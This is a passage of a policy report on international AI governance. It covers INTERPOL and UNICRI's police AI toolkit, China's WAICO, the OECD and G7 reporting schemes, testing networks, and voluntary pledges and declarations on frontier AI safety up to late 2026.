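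The participants also listed what they wanted from policymakers and international organisations. Their requests included a statement of principles, guidance on whether courts would admit AI evidence, and an "external global body" that would advise police on ethics and help with audits to check whether a system was responsible and lawful. The last request is surprising because it comes close to asking for international verification, and the participants' own systems would have been audited.

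INTERPOL and UNICRI said they would keep the list in mind, and proposed a toolkit. According to McCarthy and Eira, the two organizations preferred a toolkit to "guidelines", "regulations" or "frameworks" because it would encourage police to use AI and help them avoid harm, whereas raising concerns about implementation could make the public less willing to accept it. The document is not compulsory.

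### How the toolkit works

INTERPOL and UNICRI published the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement in June 2023, with European Union funding, and revised it in February 2024. It consists of seven documents and a guide. The guide, INTERPOL and UNICRI's *README File* (2024), recommends learning the principles first, then assessing the organisation, and then assessing the risks of a particular system. A workbook provides exercises for the last step and for the rest of the system's life.

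For example, a city police force might want facial recognition software to compare stills from shop cameras with its custody photographs, so that detectives can identify burglars.

The five principles are lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Lawfulness is the foundation for the others, and INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) turns it into a five-step test. Their example is software that searches seized phones for evidence of child abuse, but the steps also fit the burglary case.

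1. The force identifies which rights the system might affect. Here the main one is the privacy of everybody on camera or on file.
2. It looks for a legal basis. If the law does not clearly provide one, the force should not buy or use the system.
3. It states a legitimate goal. Solving burglaries would qualify, but using the software purely to try it out in the field would not.
4. It asks whether it needs the system to reach that goal, and asks again later. Once a case closes, the searches should stop.
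5. It weighs the intrusion against the goal and looks for a milder alternative, such as a product with better privacy protection or a smaller file of photographs.

A force that took this seriously might well approve the burglary searches and reject cameras that scan every face in a crowd.

Next, senior officers assess the force's own readiness using INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire* (2024). It contains 57 statements about culture, staff and procedures, such as "We invest in providing training for the end-users of our AI systems." The officers score each from 0 (untrue) to 4 (very true), and the totals place the force on one of five levels. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that at least two people score the statements separately and that the force keep the lower result. They give facial recognition as an example of what forces do at level 4.

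However, a low score does not block the purchase. If the city force comes out at level 2, the advice is to write an ethics policy, train its staff and consult the public, but it does not include postponing the purchase. The totals can also hide serious gaps. The section on culture has 18 statements, and the last three concern openness with the public, acceptance of public scrutiny and willingness to halt a system that causes harm. A force that gave itself zero for all three and full marks for the rest would score 60 out of 72, enough for level 5.

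**The risk questionnaire.** Finally, the team in charge of the software answers 24 pairs of questions about what might go wrong. For each pair, it scores the likelihood and the impact on people from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two scores. The *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (INTERPOL and UNICRI, 2024) classes a product of 1 to 3 as low risk, 4 to 6 as medium, 8 to 12 as high and 15 to 25 as extreme. An extreme risk calls for urgent action, which may mean redesigning the system or giving it up.

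The table shows how the city force might answer four of the questions, before and after it takes precautions. The scores are invented, but the precautions are on INTERPOL and UNICRI's list.

| Risk | First score (likelihood × impact) | Precaution | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false match leads to a wrongful arrest | 3 × 4 = 12, high | Formal checks on the accuracy of matches | 1 × 4 = 4, medium |
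| Poor training data cause more errors for some ethnic groups | 4 × 4 = 16, extreme | Review of the data and regular tests for bias | 2 × 4 = 8, high |
| Officers trust a match without thinking | 4 × 3 = 12, high | Compulsory training and human review | 1 × 3 = 3, low |
| A suspect has no way to challenge a match | 3 × 3 = 9, high | Complaints procedure | 1 × 3 = 3, low |

INTERPOL and UNICRI write that a force should accept only low risks and reduce all others until they are low. A harm that scores 4 for impact can never be a low risk, because even at the lowest likelihood the product of the two scores is 4. Taken literally, the advice would therefore require the city force to make a wrongful arrest less harmful, which is difficult, or do without the software.

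A force could also rate a wrongful arrest as a "moderate" harm rather than a "severe" one. The definitions allow this, because a moderate harm is significant but fairly easy to put right, and an officer might describe a night in a cell that way. The score then falls to 3 and the force can go ahead. The people who want the software make that judgement, and they report the result to a "risk owner" inside the same force.

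Police also have a second set of guidance, on facial recognition, from much the same organisations. The World Economic Forum, UNICRI, INTERPOL and the Netherlands Police jointly produced *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2022). According to AI Business' *WEF and INTERPOL draw up best practices for using facial recognition*, the framework emphasises proportional use in investigations. The framework also contains a questionnaire for police to assess themselves.

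### Testing, uptake and the Centre today

A group of 56 experts from more than 30 countries met online six times while INTERPOL and UNICRI were writing the toolkit, and over 30 reviewers commented before publication. INTERPOL then asked all its members for volunteers to try it out. National and local agencies from 15 countries, fewer than one in twelve of INTERPOL's members, tried it.

INTERPOL and UNICRI say in the guide that they used the testers' feedback for the 2024 revision. They do not name the forces or say whether any changed or dropped a system as a result, which would be the best evidence that the toolkit works. The improvements listed in INTERPOL's *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (2024) are mainly more examples, more advice on writing an AI strategy, and updates to match new law and technology. These changes suggest that testers found the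 first version hard to apply.

INTERPOL and UNICRI have promoted the toolkit widely. They presented the revised version at their fourth global meeting in Singapore in February 2024 and ran a workshop at the World Police Summit two weeks later. In July, an INTERPOL official explained the toolkit to police from Australia and New Zealand, according to ANZPAA (2024), the two countries' policing advisory agency. A University of Tokyo paper (2023) described it as reference material for each country to adapt, and predicted that the discussion of risk assessment would reach the Japanese police too. This is evidence of interest in the toolkit, but little evidence of how many forces fill in the questionnaires before they buy something.

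The work was still going on in late 2026. UNICRI lists the responsible use of new technology against crime among its priorities, and its latest publication is about transparency and public trust in police AI. It also offers AI training for child abuse investigators and a winter school on AI, ethics and human rights, planned for mid-December in Rome and online. The UN reduced its regular budget for 2026, but UNICRI depends on voluntary contributions, so a donor losing interest is a greater risk to it. The toolkit has had only minor corrections since February 2024, although UNICRI (2023) had promised regular updates to keep up with rapid change.

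### Does the guidance promote police AI?

Someone might understandably read the whole project as promotion of AI. In the foreword to the 2020 report, Beridze and his INTERPOL counterpart wrote that the question was "not if law enforcement should use AI" but how. INTERPOL states on its *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* web page that it "embraces and encourages" AI in police work. Companies were well represented at the first meeting, and TahawulTech reported that robots and facial recognition software were on display there. A police force that has worked through seven documents on responsible innovation may also find it awkward to decide against using AI.

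The documents are more cautious than the speeches. The legality test can end in a refusal, and one of the readiness statements is that AI "may not always be the right approach". INTERPOL and UNICRI also list "risk avoidance", which includes abandoning a system, among the possible responses to a bad score. A determined sceptic inside a police force could cite these passages. Still, adoption is the default, which is partly why INTERPOL and UNICRI chose the format.

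The reliance on self-assessment seems to me the greater weakness — a force that scores itself generously faces no correction from outside.

INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend independent audits, both of systems that police forces already use and of products they are considering buying. But each force decides whether to commission an audit, chooses the auditor and can ignore the findings, unless national law requires otherwise.

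The best argument for voluntary guidance is that it can reach police forces that no AI law covers. The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but it applies only in the EU, and many of INTERPOL's members have no comparable law. Without the toolkit, a force in such a country may have only vendors' sales material to guide it. DataEthics.eu's *new ai toolkit for responsible ai innovation* praised the toolkit on similar grounds, as a practical blueprint for police anywhere in the world.

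This is persuasive for police forces that mean well but lack expertise. It is much less persuasive for a force that uses AI to track journalists or opposition politicians. INTERPOL and UNICRI would have no way of knowing if such a force ignored the toolkit, or if it cited a domestic law that permits the surveillance and disregarded the requirement to respect international human rights standards.

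### Guiding users and regulating developers

The toolkit applies to police forces that use AI, including those that build their own software. It places no limits on the companies that train frontier models, so a developer could create a model with dangerous abilities without encountering any of the 24 risk questions.

Police can put some pressure on developers through their purchases. One of the readiness statements is that the force requires potential suppliers to have their systems independently audited for bias, intrusions on privacy and other harms. If many large forces insisted on this, companies that sell to police would have to comply or lose the business. It would put much less pressure on a frontier developer with a billion other customers.

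The toolkit is also not a form of monitoring. Police forces do not send their completed questionnaires to INTERPOL or UNICRI, so the two organisations cannot use them to work out which systems police have bought, how often these fail or which countries take the greatest risks. They could set up a voluntary register of police AI without a new treaty, which would give them facts they now have to gather from posters and presentations. Police forces might resist even that, because they often keep their investigative methods secret.

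This work therefore covers two of the seven functions a global body could perform, convening and a mild form of standard-setting. States have had little reason to object, because their own police wanted the help and the Netherlands and the European Union paid for much of it. UNICRI needed an agreement with one host country to open its Centre, and no government had to ratify anything or admit an inspector. When the toolkit came out, UNICRI (2023) assured governments that "national authorities retain full autonomy over their AI journey".

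The project could also start without the leading AI powers, which a regulator of frontier developers could not do. No American or Chinese police force attended the first Singapore meeting, but INTERPOL and UNICRI could still write useful advice for police elsewhere.

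## Cooperation organisations: who may join and what they do

Members of a cooperation organisation share standards, tools, training or money. Unlike a regulator, the organisation does not inspect its members or penalise them for ignoring its advice. Governments join readily because membership commits them to little. The newest such body for AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and 28 other states founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Groups led by rich democracies run three older arrangements: the OECD's work on AI, a reporting scheme that began in the G7, and a network of national AI institutes.

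### How WAICO came about

In October 2023, President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short declaration on sovereignty, equal access and development. In it, China supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI and called for a system of testing based on levels of risk. A year later, China added a plan to give developing countries AI infrastructure and technical training, according to India's World, a foreign policy magazine.

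Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The same day, China published a thirteen-point action plan that describes AI as "an international public good", according to the full text in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then China was planning its own organisation outside the UN. Guterres did not publicly object. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

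Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 as countries of the Global South. Russia is not usually counted in that group, but no Western or strongly Western-aligned state signed, and India's World expects none to join.

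Eight more states signed within about two weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam the next day. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). That is about a fifth of the UN's membership. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to add many more, mostly from the Global South.

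At least two of the 38 signatories have gone beyond signing. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the decision. Russia's government then "accepted" the agreement, which has the same legal effect as ratifying it. Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) dates the publication of that decision to 18 November. WAICO was still taking shape then, and the Chinese spokesman had said on 9 November that China would keep working to bring it into operation.

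### What the founding agreement provides

The official summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, promotes cooperation and global governance, and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

The RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three main functions in its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making sure different AI systems can work together, and supporting open-source development. India's World adds capacity-building and coordination with the UN. If members adopted a common test for medical AI, for example, a company could prepare one set of evidence for all their markets instead of 38 sets.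 This would help hospitals and exporters, but it would not reveal what a developer was training.

Article 5(1) of the agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, according to Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The Council takes decisions and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also grant observer status, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. This could let a cautious government attend without joining. The agreement sets up no inspectorate, court or scientific panel.

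The official summary does not include a voting rule for the Council, a scale of contributions, or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, said after the launch that outsiders knew little about how WAICO would function or who would fund it. These details will largely determine who controls the organisation. If each state had one vote and decisions needed a simple majority, smaller members could outvote China, while a consensus rule would give each of the 38 members a veto. China will probably pay much of the cost at first. At the launch conference, it offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). A host that pays most of the bills tends to have influence beyond its vote.

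Nothing in the official summary or the published lists of functions places obligations on frontier developers, even those in member states. They do not have to register models with WAICO, send it test results or admit its staff. Magliveras thinks WAICO could become stricter by adopting legally binding principles and guidelines, which would not require another treaty. But such rules would bind only members, and China is the only member with companies at or near the frontier. WAICO would therefore regulate Chinese developers but not their American rivals, and it is hard to see why Beijing would want that.

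Blablová suggests that treating WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body may be the wrong starting point, since Chinese officials talk more about development and closing the gap between countries. In November, the foreign ministry likewise promised practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. China also has a commercial interest. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the trained model for others to run, and Chatham House notes that it costs much less to operate than the leading American models. An organisation that promotes open-source AI in 38 countries should help such models gain users.

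### Where WAICO sits among fifteen instruments

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared China's proposal with fourteen other institutions, laws and declarations on AI. They read a public document for each and scored how strongly it emphasised certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each principle. They then combined five of these scores into an index:

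orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means the document leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means it leans towards sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues also scored breadth of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). They scored formalisation by giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

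| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Breadth | Orientation | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | 0.60 | −1.0 | 2 |
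| Seoul summit | Club | 0.55 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | States with enough capability | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| BRICS statement (Brazil, Russia, India, China and others) | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States with shared values | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
| African Union AI strategy | Region | 0.33 | +1.5 | 2 |
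| ASEAN guide (South-East Asia) | Region | 0.33 | 0.0 | 2 |
| EU AI Act | Region | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | States with shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be almost alone in being open to every state, applying no test of values, and organising its work around development. Only China's own 2023 initiative shares all three features, and it is a declaration with no staff. They also find that none of the eight Western-led instruments makes development its central aim, while six of the other seven do. They think WAICO's most likely role is to coordinate developing countries, helping them form common positions and taking those positions to the UN. Its 38 members would be a useful bloc in the General Assembly.

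The numbers are less solid than they look. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1 rather than zero. UNESCO's recommendation scores exactly +1. It is also open to all states and gives development high priority, and it falls outside the "almost empty" position by only half a point, which is one step on one principle. A slightly different reading of a single paragraph could give WAICO a neighbour. (Guey and colleagues would reply that UNESCO builds its recommendation on human rights, and that is a real difference.)

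The breadth scores are also rough. The African Union has 55 member states and the EU 27, yet both score 0.33. WAICO got 1.00 long before anyone had joined, because it was open to everyone.

Guey and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They did the coding themselves and did not formally test whether other readers would give the same scores. They chose fifteen cases from more than a hundred, and judged WAICO on early statements of intent, which are usually broader than negotiated law. Four of the five researchers are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though they declare no competing interests.

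The founding agreement has made WAICO's formalisation score of 1 out of date. WAICO now has a charter, a list of members and provision for a secretariat, which should raise the score to at least 3, level with the UN's panel and dialogue. The scale measures how complete an institution is, not how much power it has. The OECD's principles, for example, score 4 even though no company has to follow them.

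### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 members, most of them rich democracies. In 2019 it adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments, and it revised them in 2024. Under these principles, AI systems should be transparent, secure and accountable, and should respect human rights and democratic values. The OECD issued them as a recommendation, which carries political weight but creates no legal duty.

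Even so, the principles have had influence beyond the OECD's members. The G20, which includes China, endorsed a set drawn from them in June 2019, and EU lawmakers based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's. The OECD also keeps a database of national AI policies and tracks AI incidents. It relies mostly on press reports for these incidents and has no right to a company's internal records, so it learns mainly of harms that are already public.

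The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 15 founding members, including the EU, and funded expert projects on the responsible use of AI. Its founders committed it to human rights and shared democratic values, so joining was "a declaration of political kinship", as Guey and colleagues put it. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work, and the combined partnership had 44 members: the 38 OECD countries plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. It produces research, policy advice and tools, but cannot impose requirements on AI developers.

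Guey and colleagues predicted that few states would belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, and so far they are mostly right. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, three of the partnership's six members from outside the OECD, signed WAICO's founding agreement and are now in both. These governments do not seem to treat the two bodies as rival camps. A country that wants Chinese training courses and a say in OECD standards has no obvious reason to choose between them, as long as neither body asks it to give anything up.

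### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, including testing for risks before and after release, publishing a model's abilities and limits, and protecting it from theft. About 50 countries have joined a "friends group" that supports the process.

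In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework to show whether companies were following the code. A company fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies and manages risks, secures its models, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round, but none of the leading Chinese developers did.

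This comes closer to monitoring than anything WAICO or the UN does, because developers themselves supply the information and outsiders can compare the answers. But companies choose what to disclose. A developer can write at length about its tests for dangerous abilities but leave out the results, and no inspector visits to check that the tests took place. A developer can also decline to take part without breaking any rule, as with voluntary incident reporting.

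### The network of national AI institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has counterparts in several other countries. In November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" but describes the work fairly well.

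The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In the first exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how testers set up an evaluation could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Any inspection system would need this work, because if two laboratories reach different results on the same model, a government that dislikes one result can cite the other.

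The network has no treaty and no powers over developers. Its members can test any model that the public can download, but they need the developer's permission or a national law that compels access to test an unreleased one. American and British testers have had access to some models before release by agreement with the companies, but they do not automatically share everything they learn with the other members.

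China is not a member of the network. In February 2025, it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's "self-described counterpart" to the foreign institutes. Kenya belongs to the network and was also among WAICO's founders.

### Narrow and wide membership

A small group of similar states should be able to agree on stricter rules than a large and varied one, because its members trust each other more, have similar laws and have fewer conflicting interests. According to Guey and colleagues, Western-led bodies give up a larger membership for cohesion, whereas WAICO's breadth would leave it with thin norms.

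Their scores partly support this. The four bodies that admit states on the basis of shared values average 3.5 for formalisation, compared with 2 for the four that are open to all. But the BRICS statement comes from a fairly small group and scores only 1, so limiting membership does not guarantee much formal structure.

Limiting membership has not led to much stricter rules either. The members of the OECD, the G7 and the testing network could have agreed on compulsory reports or joint inspections, but they chose questionnaires and shared methods. Although these norms are more detailed than WAICO's, none of the three bodies can compel a developer to do anything.

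WAICO's breadth also still reflects mostly which countries may join, rather than which have. With 38 members, it is smaller than the 44-member Global Partnership, which Guey and colleagues score as only half as broad. WAICO may overtake it, and poorer countries would probably gain from that. For the oversight of frontier models, however, US membership would matter more than 50 other new members.

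A narrow group could still be the better place to begin. States that trust one another could develop tests and reporting rules, then open them to others once they work. But rules written without China could come to look hostile to China, and WAICO would face the same problem with any rules it wrote without the United States.

### Could any of them inspect both the United States and China?

None of these bodies could do so under its present mandate. They would need different changes to get there.

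**WAICO** has the simplest entry rule, since it is meant to be open to any state. But even if the United States joined, WAICO could inspect frontier models only if its members gave it the power to do so and it hired people able to examine them. American officials would also have to accept inspections by an organisation based in Shanghai. Beijing would presumably have much the same difficulty with inspectors who reported to the G7.

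**The OECD** would have difficulty admitting China as a full member, because all 38 existing members would have to agree and China would have to commit to their shared values. But the OECD also works with non-members. China and the United States both belong to its forum on tax transparency, where members review each other's laws and practice, sometimes by visiting the country concerned. A similar forum for AI could begin by reviewing how governments supervise their developers. Reviewing a government's laws is much less intrusive than entering a laboratory, which may be why states have accepted it for tax, but reviewers would not learn what a company was about to train.

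The Hiroshima framework could expand most quickly, since a Chinese company could in principle answer the questionnaire without its government joining anything. Expansion would add more voluntary statements. An inspection system would require companies to accept visits from people who could check their answers, which the G7 has never proposed.

**The network of institutes** has the most relevant skills, because its members already test models and compare results. The network has no treaty to amend, so its members could simply invite the Chinese association to a joint exercise. It would be easiest to start with open-weight models. In 2025 the American institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing Beijing's consent, because DeepSeek had published them. If American and Chinese testers examined the same open model and got the same result, each side would have some reason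 to believe the other's measurements. Neither side would learn anything about the other country's unreleased models.

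## Pledges and treaties: what states and companies have promised

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed voluntary pledges about advanced AI at summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and at the White House. Only one international treaty sets rules for AI systems, and at the end of October 2026 it had two of the five ratifications it needs to take effect. The European Union imposes the toughest rules that American developers face abroad.

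### One promise in three forms

Imagine a developer that is about to finish a powerful new model, and the promise "we will test before release".

The developer could make that promise in a pledge. Its chief executive signs a declaration at a summit, and the company then decides what counts as a test and when a release begins. If it skips the tests, outsiders may never find out. If they do, the company is embarrassed and perhaps loses some customers. Courts in some countries can punish a company for misleading the public, but that is hard to prove when the pledge is vague.

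Each government that ratifies a binding treaty on AI testing accepts a legal duty to make its developers test their systems, and would normally pass a law penalising those that do not. Other member governments may complain if it does not enforce the law against a favoured company, but they have to find out first, and under many treaties their main source of information is that government's own reports.

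A treaty can also create a body that checks compliance. Its staff would receive the test results, repeat some of the tests or visit the developer, and tell all the members if a company had released an untested model. Such a body may have no power to punish violators. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, leaves penalties to its member states and the UN, but its inspectors make it much harder to break the treaty in secret.

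No international agreement on AI has a body like that.

### Four summits

The summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, the United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together with the other participants. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that states should help test models before release.

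| Summit | Main text | Signatories | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on setting thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 | United States, United Kingdom |
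| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on sharing the benefits of AI | More than 80 | None among the leading AI powers |

China took part in Seoul but did not sign. In Paris, the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there.

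The number of signatures is a poor guide to progress. It roughly tripled between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, while the subject shifted from dangerous models to access, investment and development. Ministers at Seoul had at least planned to agree on the level of risk at which a model becomes unacceptable, which any regulator would need to know, but they did not produce those thresholds at the later summits. The signatures at Bletchley were a somewhat better sign of progress, because the United States and China both signed a text about catastrophic risk, but it committed them to little beyond further talks.

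### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

Companies made the most specific promises of the series. In Seoul, 16 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess its frontier models for severe risks, including before release, and to decide what level of risk was intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level, and to publish a framework explaining how it would do this in time for the Paris summit of February 2025.

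In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such a framework. All 12 had signed in Seoul, so 12 of the 20 signatories had complied. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but none of the three Chinese signatories.

It is easier to check that a company has published a framework than that it follows it, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published detailed results of its safety tests more than a month later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it had kept them and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, but said the institute had received it only after the release. The commitments set no deadline for publishing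 results and did not require a government to test the model before release, so both sides could defend their reading. A treaty obligation to test before release would have required definitions of "test" and "release".

Companies can also rewrite their promises. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to allow itself weaker safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Such changes can be defended, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But this defense implies that pledges are weakest under intense competition, when the tests probably matter most.

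### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a voluntary code called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The companies agreed to set up internal controls on what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. Each also agreed to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

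An external audit is more than the Seoul commitments required. If the auditor has full access and publishes its findings, a company would struggle to falsely claim that it had tested a model. But a committee of the company's own board evaluates the findings, and the government announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, and said he would name somebody to oversee it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they seldom have access to the evidence.

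In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, security and transparency. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting trained models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores could understate compliance, because a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe.

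The 2026 text allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta likewise called it a start. But Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Six weeks later, President Macron gathered about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. They produced a text that contains promises by both states and companies. Macron's office published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government calls it the "Paris Declaration".

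The version in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. (The count varies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, gives six states and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI of Japan.)

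Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris accord, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Stanciuc also notes that Google and Meta did not sign. Nvidia and xAI are missing too, so only two of the six companies in the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the Paris one. No Chinese developer signed either accord.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Outsiders could then compare companies' results, which they often cannot do now. The companies would presumably decide which findings are sensitive.

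On responsibility, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The force of this commitment depends on those authorities. The EU has legal standards for frontier models, while the American federal government relies on the companies' voluntary code. Policymakers also "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

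Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That support is also subject to "existing practices and arrangements". The text does not require developers to wait for outside testing to finish before releasing a model.

Developers make a firmer promise about shutdowns, committing to mechanisms that can stop a model, "including during training and internal use". Internal use matters because a company's most capable system is often one that only its staff can use, though much of the public debate concerns models on sale. The commitment covers operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of an open-weight model running on other people's machines. For those models, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

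The signatories endorse rapid alerts about serious incidents and signs of coming harm. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. The closest the signatories come to supporting an international body is recognising the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

That wording falls well short of a decision to create a mechanism, and slightly short of a decision to study one. It doesn't specify who will explore the idea or by when. Diplomats sometimes use such phrases to keep a contested idea under discussion until more governments accept it. A small group of governments could start exchanging incident reports without waiting for the UN, where states had dropped a similar proposal in 2025, but it is hard to predict from one clause whether they will.

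The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it lacked teeth. The criticism is fair about enforcement, but the text covers training, internal use, incident reports and outside evaluation, and it commits both companies and governments. It would be a reasonable outline for a treaty if the signatories removed most of its qualifications and the countries with the most developers joined.

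### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring in those countries. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in September 2026 that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to act as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the proposal the Manchester Compact and warned that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.

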